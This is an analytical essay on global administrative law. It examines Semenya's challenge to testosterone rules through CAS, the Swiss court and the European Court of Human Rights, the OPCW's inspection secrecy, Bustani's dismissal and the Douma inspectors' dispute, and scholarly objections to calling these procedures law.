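Swiss law allows only five grounds for challenging an international arbitration award. Four concern matters such as the tribunal's composition, its jurisdiction and the parties' right to be heard. The fifth, incompatibility with public policy, was the only one that let Semenya attack the substance of the award. The court defines public policy as the essential and widely recognised values that should underpin every legal system. This test is very hard to meet. Neither a clear legal error nor an obviously false finding of fact is enough, and a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights is not in itself a ground of appeal. The court also had to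 accept the facts as CAS had found them.

Semenya compared the relationship between an athlete and a world federation to the one between a citizen and a state. The Swiss judges found this partly persuasive but doubted that discrimination by a private body could violate public policy. They did not decide the point, because they considered the outcome neither unjustified nor unreasonable. CAS had put off the hardest question, whether athletes could stay below the limit, until there was experience of the rules, and had left room to reconsider it in a later case. The Swiss court relied on that postponement instead of examining the question itself.

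Such restraint makes sense in commercial arbitration, where both companies chose the arbitrators partly to stay out of court, but it is much harder to defend when one side had no choice but to arbitrate. Haynes (2026), in *Semenya v. Switzerland. Application No. 10934/21*, notes that the court had only once overturned a CAS award on public policy grounds. The court gave Semenya a reasoned judgment, but its review of the award was weak.

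### What the European Court of Human Rights decided

In July 2023 a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by four votes to three on both points, that Switzerland had violated the ban on discrimination in connection with Semenya's private life and that she had lacked an effective remedy. Switzerland asked for the case to go to the Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, so the judgment never became final. Cooper (2025), in *Intervention*, suggests that the wait for the second judgment reduced the influence of the first and may have contributed to more restrictive approaches by sports federations.

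The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights gave its judgment on 10 July 2025. The votes come from the court's summary, *Violation of international athlete’s right to a fair hearing* (2025).

| Complaint | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fair hearing (Article 6) | Admissible | Unanimous |
| Fair hearing (Article 6) | Switzerland violated the right | 15–2 |
| Private life, effective remedy and discrimination (Articles 8, 13 and 14) | Inadmissible, as outside Switzerland's jurisdiction | 13–4 |

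The majority reasoned that a state is normally responsible only for what happens on its territory. Semenya lived in South Africa, and the federation had made its rules in Monaco. Her appeal to a Swiss court gave her a right to fair proceedings in that court, but it did not make Switzerland responsible for the rules.

On fairness, the judges accepted that a private body may impose arbitration. But they required a "particularly rigorous examination" by the Swiss court when a federation has imposed CAS's exclusive jurisdiction on an athlete, the dispute concerns the athlete's civil rights, and domestic law treats those rights as fundamental. They found that the Swiss court had fallen short in Semenya's case, mainly because it interpreted public policy so narrowly. The Swiss court had not properly examined whether athletes could stay below the limit, which was central to her argument, or followed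 up the arbitrators' doubts about the two longer races and about confidentiality. It had also dismissed, without thorough examination, her comparison with the case of the footballer Matuzalem, in which it had found a CAS award contrary to public policy.

The Grand Chamber did not decide whether the testosterone rules were discriminatory or violated Semenya's private life, and the chamber's 2023 findings on those points no longer stand. The Grand Chamber also did not annul the rules, the CAS award or the Swiss judgment. Semenya had not claimed damages, and the court ordered Switzerland to pay her €80,000 for costs and expenses.

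Four judges dissented on jurisdiction, arguing that courts in Europe cannot disregard fundamental rights just because a dispute comes from specialised arbitration. Haynes agrees and points to the case of Michel Platini, a former vice-president of FIFA, world football's governing body. The Strasbourg court had accepted jurisdiction over Platini's complaint about his private life after he, too, lost at CAS and in the Swiss court. The Grand Chamber distinguished his case because FIFA is a Swiss association and the arbitration was domestic. Haynes finds this distinction too fine, since the same Swiss court had supervised both arbitrations and Semenya had attended her CAS hearing in Lausanne.

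Weible, Cerqueira and Viret (2025), in *The Legal Implications of the Semenya Ruling from a Swiss perspective*, find the majority's approach easier to defend. They argue that Monaco is responsible for protecting people from violations by associations based there, and that Switzerland cannot supervise private bodies abroad. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility between states, but the arbitration clause steers athletes away from Monaco's courts, which makes it hard for them to hold Monaco responsible. A federation can therefore affect which rights its athletes can enforce by having its headquarters in one country and its arbitration in another.

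The EU judges in *Kadi* could annul the measure before them, while the Strasbourg court could only find fault with how Switzerland had reviewed the award.

### After the judgment

World Athletics replaced the disputed rules on 1 September 2025, less than two months after the judgment. The new rules require athletes entering women's events to take a one-time genetic test. On 2 October Semenya announced through her lawyer that she would not ask the Swiss court to reopen her case. Weible and her co-authors doubt that reopening it would have achieved much, because the court requires a current interest in the outcome and might have declined to rule on regulations that no longer applied. An athlete affected by the new rules can challenge them, but would have to start again at CAS.

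Litigation this slow offers little to athletes, whose careers are short. Haynes names other runners affected by the DSD rules, including Francine Niyonsaba of Burundi, an Olympic silver medallist, and Margaret Wambui of Kenya. Two Namibian teenagers, Christine Mboma and Beatrice Masilingi, had to withdraw from the 400 metres a few weeks before the Tokyo Olympics.

It is also unclear how much the Swiss court will change. The Grand Chamber never defined a "particularly rigorous" examination, and the Swiss statute lists the same grounds of appeal for sports and commercial cases. The court could interpret public policy more broadly in sports cases, or develop a separate ground of appeal, although it has previously regarded that as a matter for the legislature. Weible and colleagues expect it to explain its judgments more fully while staying within the existing limits, which would not necessarily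 improve athletes' chances of winning.

The EU's Court of Justice is also adding pressure. Sportlegis (2025) draws a parallel with that court's rulings on the Belgian football club Seraing and the International Skating Union, which also concern effective judicial review where arbitration is compulsory. Those rulings rest on EU law, which Swiss courts are not bound to apply.

### Whether the arbitrators are independent

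CAS belongs to the International Council of Arbitration for Sport, a private foundation. The Swiss court has regarded CAS as sufficiently independent of the federations since 2003. The Strasbourg court agreed in 2018, in a case brought by the footballer Adrian Mutu and the speed skater Claudia Pechstein, but two judges dissented (Hinz 2025, *The ECtHR’s Final Ruling in Semenya v Switzerland*). In 2025 the Grand Chamber acknowledged that federations have structural control over sports arbitration, but treated CAS's independence as outside the scope of the case. Judge Kateřina Šimáčková would have decided that question against CAS, objecting that it rests on a private agreement, not on law, and that sports bodies largely run and finance the foundation behind it. She thought the limited Swiss appeal could not make up for this.

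*Chand* is good evidence that CAS arbitrators can rule against a powerful federation. The panel members also had respectable credentials. Annabelle Bennett, an Australian federal judge, chaired both panels, and Semenya's own choice, Hugh Fraser, was a retired Canadian judge who had run at the 1976 Olympics. But the federation appointed the same Swiss lawyer, Hans Nater, in both cases. Athletics South Africa objected to having members of the *Chand* panel decide *Semenya*, and the board of the International Council rejected the objection. A federation that appears before CAS repeatedly can learn how particular arbitrators think, while most athletes have no chance to do so. Athletes who doubt an arbitrator's impartiality must also take their objection to the International Council, whose own independence is disputed.

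There is a strong case for having a specialised tribunal of some kind. Athletes from many countries compete in the same race, so they need the same rules. If national courts decided eligibility separately, a runner might qualify in one country but not in another. The Strasbourg court has accepted that a single tribunal can promote uniformity and legal certainty and can rule quickly and cheaply. CAS took about ten months in Semenya's case, compared with fifteen for the Swiss court and more than four years in Strasbourg. Expertise is a weaker argument, because the arbitrators were lawyers and judges who learned the biology from expert witnesses, as an ordinary court would have done.

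Weible and colleagues find the Grand Chamber's position hard to follow. If CAS is an independent tribunal, they see no obvious reason for closer review. If it is not, its decisions are merely the private acts of sports associations, and athletes should be able to challenge them in the ordinary courts of the country where the federation is based, which would probably end CAS. The dilemma is less severe than they suggest, since independent trial courts are also subject to appeal, and athletes' lack of consent is a good reason to check an arbitrator's work more carefully. Closer review would not reduce the federations' influence over the foundation. Reducing their role in financing and running it would address Šimáčková's main objection and preserve a single tribunal, but the federations have little reason to agree.

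## The chemical weapons inspectorate: secrecy and political pressure

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, has overseen the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and nearly every state is a member. World Athletics had to put its evidence before arbitrators who could test it, but the OPCW gathers evidence inside chemical plants and military bases, and governments admit its inspectors partly because it promises to keep most of what they see secret. This limits how far the OPCW can fulfil the four duties. But in two disputes with its own officials, a tribunal found that it had denied them due process.

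### Routine and challenge inspections

Each member declares the plants on its territory that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations. If a plant handles chemicals that can be used to make weapons but also have limited commercial uses, the government gets at least 48 hours' notice and the visit lasts no more than 96 hours. For more common industrial chemicals, the notice is 120 hours and the visit is limited to 24 hours. The OPCW and the government often sign an agreement for a particular plant beforehand that sets out where inspectors may go, how they take samples and which records they may read.

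Any member state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site there, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the inspection only if 31 of them vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. An accused government therefore can't block an inspection with the help of a few allies. The Security Council's 2011 rule on removing names from its terrorism list is similar, in that a removal goes ahead unless a large majority acts to prevent it.

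The accused government can still protect its secrets through "managed access". It may get only 12 hours' warning before the team lands, but it then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site. During that time, inspectors monitor the exits and the two sides negotiate over what the team will see. The government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a limited number of buildings at random. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

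No state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so these rules remain largely untested. A state that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing.

### What the treaty gives to states, firms and the public

Under the Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the director-general thinks its release could damage that state or the working of the treaty. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and colleagues may see it only if their work requires it. The OPCW can publish general information when its member states decide to, and anything else if the state concerned expressly agrees. Performance reviews specifically cover how well staff keep secrets, and staff must keep them even after they leave.

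When someone appears to have leaked information, the director-general must investigate and can punish the staff responsible. In serious cases the director-general may also waive their immunity from national courts. If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, a special commission appointed by the members considers the dispute. The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff.

| Duty | Member states | Firms | The public |
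|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Other members' declarations and general reports on inspections | No right of their own to OPCW documents | General information that members agree to release |
| Participation | Votes, negotiations over access, and comments on reports about their own sites | A part in the visit, arranged through their government | None |
| Reasons | Findings about their own sites, and data on whether others are complying | Whatever their government passes on | None for a particular inspection |
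| Review | The Council and the Conference of all members; the confidentiality commission | None at the OPCW | None |

Member states do fairly well under this system. They can't keep their declarations from one another, and a state that dislikes an inspection report can have its comments attached. Firms are in a weaker position, though they may have most to lose from a leak. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) lists possible damage to a company among the factors that decide how sensitive information is, but a company depends on its government for nearly everything else. For example, an Indian bill reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon made a national authority responsible for negotiating agreements about plants, coordinating inspections and protecting confidential data. If an inspector sold a company's process to a competitor, the company could not claim compensation from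 the OPCW and would have to persuade its government to take up the matter.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, protects secrets in much the same way but gives governments a stronger form of review. Its model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s requires it to guard commercial and industrial secrets, and allows it to publish summaries about nuclear material only if its Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. A government that disagrees with the agency about how to interpret or apply the agreement can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Each side appoints one, and those two choose the third. Claims for damage caused by inspections are settled under ordinary international law, whereas the OPCW disclaims liability for leaks. However, the arbitrators can't review the gravest decision, a Board finding that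 the agency can't verify that a country has kept nuclear material out of weapons. The agreement also doesn't let firms or members of the public start an arbitration.

The OPCW's own employees have the best access to a judge. They can take employment disputes to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva, which hears such cases for many international bodies and whose judgments bind those bodies. The OPCW's first director-general took his case there after the organization's members dismissed him.

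### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a second term, ending in May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign, and the US government then accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani has said that its real motive was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, since OPCW inspections there could have weakened the case for war. The tribunal did not decide whether he was right.

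In March the United States' motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the Executive Council. It needed the support of two-thirds of the whole Council but received 17 votes, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed Bustani with immediate effect, by 48 votes to seven with 43 abstentions. Abstentions had the same effect as votes against in the Council, but the Conference ignores them when it calculates a two-thirds majority. The motion therefore passed even though fewer than half of the 98 states that voted or abstained supported it.

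The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, first addressed whether the judges could hear the case. The OPCW argued that its head was not a member of staff, and that the Conference's decision was political and therefore beyond the review of any employment tribunal. The judges rejected both arguments. The treaty requires the director-general, like the inspectors, to take no instructions from governments, and so treats the head as an international civil servant. The judges held that ending a civil servant's appointment early is an administrative decision, even when the reasons are political and the organisation's highest body makes it.

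The OPCW also objected that Bustani had skipped its internal appeals council. But that council had been set up under his own authority, and his successor would have made the final decision on its advice. Both sides accepted that the procedure was unsuitable. The judges concluded that he could bring his complaint directly to them, because otherwise no judicial body would have examined it.

On the merits, the tribunal found that the Conference had met lawfully and had broad powers over the OPCW's affairs. But the only reason the Conference's resolution gave for removing Bustani was a "lack of confidence" in him, which the judges considered extremely vague. They reasoned that officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if members could dismiss the head whenever they liked. They left open removal for grave misconduct, provided that an independent and impartial body first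 heard the defence. Bustani had answered the American accusations, but only before the governments that were about to vote on them.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside. It awarded Bustani the pay he would have received until May 2005, less anything the OPCW had already paid him for leaving, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million in moral damages, which he intended to give to the OPCW's technical assistance programme for developing countries.

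He did not return to his post because he had not asked for reinstatement. The tribunal might well have refused such a request, since its statute lets it award compensation where reinstatement is impossible or inadvisable, and another director-general, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had been in office for about a year.

The judgment is a striking example of review because an employment tribunal annulled a decision by a security organisation's governing body. But its reasoning has a weakness. The commentary *Casenote* observes that the head of an international organisation has a dual position and is more than an employee. Governments have to trust the person who decides where inspectors go, and may have good reason to lose that trust over something short of grave misconduct. Under the tribunal's approach, an honest but incompetent head could be very hard to remove before the end of the term.

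The protection also came too late to keep Bustani in office. The United States had already got the change of leadership it wanted, and the OPCW had to pay the damages, though other governments had opposed the dismissal or abstained. A hearing by an independent panel before the Conference voted would have protected the office much better. The panel could have tested the allegations of mismanagement and published its conclusions, leaving any members who disagreed to explain why. Requiring the support of two-thirds of all members would also have prevented 48 states from removing him when most members had not voted to do so.

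Neither safeguard would address financial pressure. Bustani told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Sabrina Dallafior, the new director-general, told staff that operations would pause in December, and the shortage threatened work to destroy banned munitions in Syria. Deutsch does not report that Washington was trying to influence a particular decision, but a director-general who depends on one government for so much money has a reason to avoid offending it.

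### The dispute over Douma

Bustani later supported two OPCW inspectors who said the organisation had mishandled an investigation in Syria. On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. An OPCW fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible. Syria and its ally Russia claimed that rebels had staged the attack.

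In May 2019 a group of British-based academics who defended the Syrian government's account published a leaked engineering paper by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In January 2020 he told a meeting of Security Council members that the investigating team had had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had occurred, according to a summary circulated by the United Nations (2020).

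The other inspector, Brendan Whelan, had written most of the mission's first draft report. According to Whelan (2026), the final report omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. In 2019, using the name "Alex", he spoke of efforts to exclude some inspectors and stop them from raising concerns. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents what they really show about Douma investigation* (2019) quotes sympathetic third parties who relayed his account. Other critics wanted the OPCW to publish the work of the outside engineers it had relied on. *How the OPCW’s investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* called this a first step towards resolving the contradiction with Henderson's paper.

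Fernando Arias, then the director-general, said that the mission had left out Henderson's paper because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside its remit, SABC News reported. This was not a very good reason, because whether the cylinders fell from the air also bears on whether there was an attack at all, and the mission had itself hired three experts to study them. The OPCW had a better answer, which was that Henderson had not seen some of the evidence. He had played a minor supporting role, and the mission did most of its analysis after he had stopped helping it and Whelan had left the organisation.

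The OPCW's later work supports its original conclusion. In January 2023, after an investigation of nearly two years, a separate team with authority to assign blame found that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. There is far less evidence for the claim that rebels staged the attack. But an inspectorate can reach the right conclusion and still fail to answer a serious objection. If toxicologists the OPCW consulted thought the deaths did not fit with chlorine, the original report should have given their view and explained why the mission disagreed.

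### The inquiry into the leaks

Arias ordered an inquiry in July 2019. His deputy led it with help from two outside investigators, according to *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General at the Briefing to States* (Melono, 2020). They interviewed 29 people. Henderson refused to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW said its procedures did not allow.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls Henderson "Inspector A" and Whelan "Inspector B". It says that Henderson hired university professors to help with his study after the mission's leader told him not to contact outsiders. He gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material, but investigators found documents and images on it that were in the OPCW's highest category of secrecy. He also showed his paper to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see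 it. The investigators found that Whelan had kept discussing highly classified information with staff after he left. They called both men's breaches deliberate and serious, but did not find enough evidence that either had sent Henderson's paper to the website.

The inquiry did not examine whether the OPCW had dealt properly with the inspectors' scientific objections. Its report cited a letter from Whelan to Arias, challenging the Douma findings, as a sign that Whelan wanted to keep influencing the investigation. Whelan had written to Arias in March 2019, shortly after the final Douma report appeared. By his account, Arias did not reply until June, and then answered none of his points and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. Whelan also quotes an internal email telling staff that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan is a party to the dispute, but the OPCW itself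 later submitted the email to the ILO tribunal in its own defence.

Arias received the complaint, ordered the inquiry and imposed the punishment. The confidentiality annex allows this, but Arias was also defending a report his organisation had published, so he was badly placed to judge one of its critics.

Whelan challenged the penalty, which included a ban on future employment at the OPCW, and won in late 2025. The ILO tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the organisation had not properly told him the charges, according to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*. It awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026) points out that he had at first sought €350,000 and that the case did not concern the truth of his claims about Douma. His supporters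 have treated the judgment as proof that the attack was staged, but it does not support that conclusion.

The Syrian government could seek an explanation more easily than the scientist who had drafted the first report. He could not get his objections answered in private. In April 2020 the government sent the OPCW written questions about the inquiry and asked for their publication, and the OPCW (2020) published them with its response. The OPCW later blamed the Syrian air force for the attack.

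### What an inspectorate can disclose

The OPCW had good reasons to keep much of the Douma file secret. Witnesses could face reprisals, and outside experts might refuse to help if governments could identify them. Russia also had an interest in learning what investigators knew. In April 2018, as Al-Bab recounts, Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a neighbouring car park.

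The next day Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, read out part of a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The laboratory had found traces of the chemical BZ, and Lavrov suggested that this, rather than a Russian-developed nerve agent, had poisoned Skripal. A few days later the OPCW explained that the BZ came from a control sample it had used to check that the laboratory was working properly. A government had used the report selectively even though it was confidential, and the OPCW had to disclose a little more to correct the misunderstanding.

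The OPCW can't give public notice of a particular inspection and invite comments, because a suspect would have time to move the evidence. Publishing full inspection reports would expose industrial secrets and military sites, and open hearings could endanger witnesses. Strong forms of transparency and public participation are therefore impossible in individual cases. But the OPCW could invite public comment on draft rules for assessing evidence or handling disagreement among inspectors, because such rules need not disclose anything about a site.

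The inspectorate could give its reasons in two versions, a full text for the inspected state and officials with clearance, and an edited one for everyone else. Petitioners on the Security Council's terrorism list already receive an edited version after a decision. For Douma, an edited report could have summarised the toxicologists' opinion and the mission's answer without naming anyone. Inspectors who disagree with a report could also have a right to send written objections to a scientist outside the mission and receive a written reply. They would then have less reason to go to the press, and no need to take classified documents with them.

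Secrecy restricts review less than it restricts any of the other duties. The OPCW's staff regulations already send disputes to the ILO tribunal, provided that the arrangements protect confidential information. *When the Exception Becomes the Rule* (Fishman, 2021) explains that accused staff must normally have access to all the evidence against them, though the tribunal has had to balance this against confidentiality in harassment cases. A panel with security clearance could similarly hear complaints from a company that thinks inspectors have mishandled its secrets, and the same arrangement might suit inspections of AI developers. Some governments would probably refuse to show the panel their most sensitive material, but the panel could at least tell the company which parts of its complaint it had been unable to check.

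## Two objections: that it is not law, and that it makes unaccountable power look legitimate

Bustani could challenge his dismissal because the OPCW had agreed to let a tribunal judge its employment disputes. Most duties in global administrative law have no such backing, so some lawyers deny that they are law at all. Other critics, several of them concerned chiefly with poorer countries, accept that international bodies often follow these procedures but think the procedures make those bodies look better than they are.

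### What would make it law

Kingsbury (2009), in *The Concept of 'Law' in Global Administrative Law*, gave the programme's fullest answer to the lawyers. He starts from the work of the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who treated law as a social practice. For Hart, a legal system has rules of conduct and further rules for identifying, changing and applying them. The most important of these further rules is the rule of recognition, the shared test by which officials decide what counts as law. British judges, for instance, treat an act of Parliament as law because Parliament passed it, whether or not they think it wise. Officials must also feel bound by the rules for reasons other than fear of punishment or hope of reward. Hart's theory suits global bodies better than older theories did because it does not require a sovereign who issues commands and punishes disobedience.

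Kingsbury admits that GAL, taken as a single system, fails Hart's test. It has "no great charters, no celebrated courts", and the people who practise it share no rule of recognition. He thinks separate rules of recognition may exist within particular sectors. International sport is probably the best candidate, since federations, national anti-doping agencies and the arbitrators in Lausanne largely agree on which codes and awards bind an athlete. Bank supervisors would never consult those codes, but they have other sources that they accept among themselves. Kingsbury is sure that officials in such sectors have habits of recognition, but less sure that anyone could derive a rule from them.

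The officials of a sector could agree to recognise almost anything as law, so Kingsbury adds a condition he calls "publicness". In a modern democracy, he argues, people expect law to come from the whole society and to deal with matters that concern it as a society. A body that claims to make law, or wants others to treat its decisions as law, therefore takes on the standards people associate with public law. It should keep within its rules, give reasons supported by facts, use means in proportion to its ends, follow accepted procedures and respect some basic human rights. A sector's rule of recognition could then limit law to rules that meet these standards. Private regulators are covered only through their dealings with public institutions.

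A national judge asks whether or not a rule is valid. Beyond the state, often nobody has the authority to answer that question, so Kingsbury also asks how much weight an official should give to another body's decision. A health ministry might give more weight to a foreign standard-setter that had published a draft and answered comments than to one that had met in private. On Kingsbury's account, publicness counts for more when a rule lacks a firm legal source, when people resist it, and when it affects individuals' basic rights and welfare. He does not claim that publicness has already become a general condition of validity.

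The weak point in this argument is that publicness seems to need a public. A French statute has the authority of a whole society, at least in theory, but a Basel capital rule does not. Kingsbury deals with this by applying the requirement to public bodies rather than to a global public. This makes the requirement usable but more modest, because the regulator only has to behave as a public authority should, even though no public gave it authority.

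Ming-Sung Kuo's reply, which has the same main title, focuses on consent. *The concept of 'law' in global administrative law* treats GAL as law that doesn't rest on the consent of states and must therefore establish both that it is law and that it is legitimate. Consent matters in practice because it lets a government leave. Mitchell and Farnik, in *Global Administrative Law*, give the example of Bolivia, which announced in May 2007 that it was leaving the World Bank's centre for investment arbitration. Its president thought the centre was biased towards multinational companies. A government can't so easily leave an informal network whose standards its banks will have to meet anyway. Kuo's longer paper, *Inter-Public Legality or Post-Public Legitimacy?*, also bears on the move from validity to weight. If legality is a matter of degree, it is hard to say where a legal judgment ends and a political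 one begins.

Paul Craig, a British administrative lawyer sympathetic to the programme, thinks GAL may well be law but that Kingsbury cannot defend it as Hart would. A positivist such as Hart identifies law by its source, whereas publicness is a matter of content. Kingsbury replied in 2020 that a state already has a rule of recognition, backed by its power to coerce, so its officials are not free to invent another. Where no state is in charge, the participants have to settle on a rule, and they can include standards of content. This seems fair in theory, but in practice the participants are mostly the regulators and the officials who regularly deal with them, so they would be setting the test for whether their own work counts as law.

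### Law or good management

The legal theorist Alexander Somek made a simpler objection in 2009, which Kingsbury quotes. When an agency publishes its drafts and answers comments, an observer can say that it is obeying administrative law, but Somek points out that such processes "can equally plausibly also be described as mere instances of permissible conduct". The agency may simply be doing something useful that it is not obliged to do.

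This is awkward for GAL because its scholars begin by collecting examples of what regulators do, and no number of examples will show whether the regulators were obliged to do it. A better test is what happens when a regulator stops. If the Basel Committee stopped inviting comments on its drafts, banks would certainly complain, but it is hard to name the rule it would have broken. Other sceptics go further and suspect that GAL is a theory of management presented in the language of law and rights.

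Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, asked in 2017 what anyone gains by calling these norms law. He answered that to call norms law is to claim that it would be right to enforce them, where that is feasible and the enforcers follow the system's own rules, even if no enforcement exists yet. Without this claim, he thought, transparency and review would amount only to "international organization ethics", and a body that neglected them would deserve no more than criticism.

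Murphy's test gives sensible results for the bodies examined so far. The UN's duty to offer Haiti's cholera victims a way to settle their claims is law because it is in a treaty and enforcing it would be proper, even though nobody could. A duty on Codex committees to answer every comment in writing is not law, since hardly anyone presents it as enforceable. The test also separates law from effectiveness. The UN ignored a binding duty in Haiti, while the Security Council's sanctions committee has never rejected its Ombudsperson's advice to remove a name, although it is free to do so.

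Judges enforced procedural duties in these disputes without needing GAL as a separate body of law. They relied on the EU's own guarantees of fundamental rights in *Kadi*, a trade agreement's ban on arbitrary discrimination in *Shrimp-Turtle*, and the European Convention on Human Rights in *Semenya*. Whether GAL is law therefore matters most where no other law imposes these duties, as in much international standard-setting.

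Whether global administrative law counts as law can have practical consequences. A court can annul a decision for breaking the law, but normally not for falling short of best practice. An international body can also abandon a mere practice as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The public lawyer Jason Varuhas suggested to Kingsbury that calling everything law could also make administration rigid, as officials turn flexible habits into formal requirements. Some international lawyers would prefer to build the duties into ordinary public international law, whose basic authority every government accepts. Kingsbury agrees that this is the right long-term aim but doubts it is attainable yet. It is plainly attainable for a single organisation, because the founding states can put the duties in the treaty.

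### Chimni on fair procedure and unfair rules

B. S. Chimni objects that GAL covers procedure and leaves out the content of the rules. In *Co-option and Resistance* (2005), he argues that the two are inseparable, because procedure affects the rules and powerful actors can use it for their own purposes. He holds that international law and institutions now have an "imperial character". A transnational capitalist class shapes them to its own advantage, and the governments of poorer countries increasingly act as their local administrators. If such an institution starts to consult people and publish its reasons, outsiders may wrongly conclude that it has become responsive to the poor. Large companies also have the resources to make the best use of any new procedure.

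Chimni's reading of *Shrimp-Turtle* shows how this can happen. Supporters of GAL treat the case as a victory for due process, but he looks at what the United States gained. In earlier disputes over tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, trade panels had rejected one country's use of import bans to pursue its environmental policy abroad. The shrimp rulings accepted such a ban, provided that the United States treated exporting countries fairly and tried to negotiate with them. Those countries gained a hearing but lost the argument that such a ban was unlawful in itself.

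That is a strong point, and the later history of the ban mostly supports it. Chimni also quotes the trade scholar Greg Shaffer, who wrote that the State Department had merely revised its procedures while still requiring foreign trawlers to use the American turtle excluder device. This overstates the case, because the revised guidelines also accepted comparable programmes without the device. It is harder to answer Shaffer's more general worry that an official can follow every step of a fair procedure having already decided the outcome, and that an international tribunal will have great difficulty detecting this.

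Chimni then turns to India, which, unlike global bodies, has elections, an established administrative law and courts that enforce it. He quotes the Indian jurist Upendra Baxi, who wrote that the judges' great statements about fairness had little relevance for landless labourers, prisoners, beggars and others at the bottom of society. Baxi accused the middle classes of manipulating administrative law to stop it from helping such people. If the poorest Indians cannot use their own country's law, they are unlikely to do better with a global body. But freeing Indian officials from any duty to hear people wouldn't necessarily help the poor, and Chimni doesn't suggest it. He thinks laws on access to information, and social movements willing to use them, can make administrative law serve ordinary people.

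### Names, values and rival publics

Marks (2005) begins *Naming Global Administrative Law* with the power of a name. In the 1960s and 1970s, people began to call the abduction, secret detention, torture and murder of people in parts of Latin America "disappearance". The word connected crimes that had seemed separate, made them a public issue and led people to demand investigations. Marks observes that something similar happened when somebody first spoke of "globalization" or "biodiversity".

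The name "global administrative law" also makes separate things, such as a comment period in Basel and a complaints panel in Washington, look like parts of one developing order, and the word "law" makes it seem that this order restrains the people in charge. The word could therefore make power more respectable, whereas "disappearance" drew attention to an abuse of power. Merli, in *Was ist Global Administrative Law*, thinks the project would probably have attracted less notice as "international administrative law". But a name can also help critics, who find it easier to accuse a body of breaking an established norm than of failing to imitate some other body.

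In *Global Administrative Law* (2006), the British public lawyer Carol Harlow asks where global principles would come from. Two of the sources she considers are the procedural principles of national administrative law and the rule-of-law values that supporters of free trade promote. These are largely Western in origin, and she worries that exporting them will protect Western interests and may not suit developing countries. *Whose Administrative Law is it Anyway?* (Barak-Erez and Perez, 2013) likewise traces the global norms that now influence national agencies to "neo-liberal, capitalist origins".

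Their opening example is a 2011 Australian law that made tobacco companies sell cigarettes in drab brown packets without logos. Philip Morris's Hong Kong subsidiary had bought the group's Australian company only months before the government introduced the law, and it brought a claim under an investment treaty. Ukraine, Honduras and the Dominican Republic filed complaints at the WTO. Australia kept its law, but it had to defend a public health measure in several places at once.

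Still, the origin of a principle does not show that it harms those who adopt it. The Haitian victims asked the UN for a hearing, and Kadi, a Saudi, asked to see the evidence against him. Harlow's concern applies better to the elaborate American form of these duties, with its long written records and lawyers for every party. A government with few lawyers may find that form more of a burden than a protection.

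In *The pluralism of global administrative law*, Nico Krisch, who co-wrote the founding article, identifies a problem that better procedure cannot solve. Anyone who wants to make a regulator accountable must first say to whom. National publics, the community of states and a cosmopolitan public of individuals everywhere compete for priority, and they often want different things. American officials faced this problem over shrimp imports, when they had to answer both to a court at home and to the WTO, neither of which had any duty to consider the other's public.

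Choosing a procedure therefore partly determines whose complaints will count. The founders of GAL put off the question of global democracy, though answering it would have helped them justify such choices. Unless some political ideal underlies the duties, anyone who finds them useful can invoke them, whether a refugee or a pharmaceutical company.

### The shared argument

These writers do not all hold the same view, but their objections can be combined into a single argument:

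1. Global bodies tend to make rules that favour powerful states and companies.
2. The four duties change how a body reaches its decisions, but leave its powers and its membership as they were.
3. Powerful participants make the best use of the procedures, so the procedures seldom change decisions in favour of weaker people.
4. The procedures nonetheless make the body look more legitimate.
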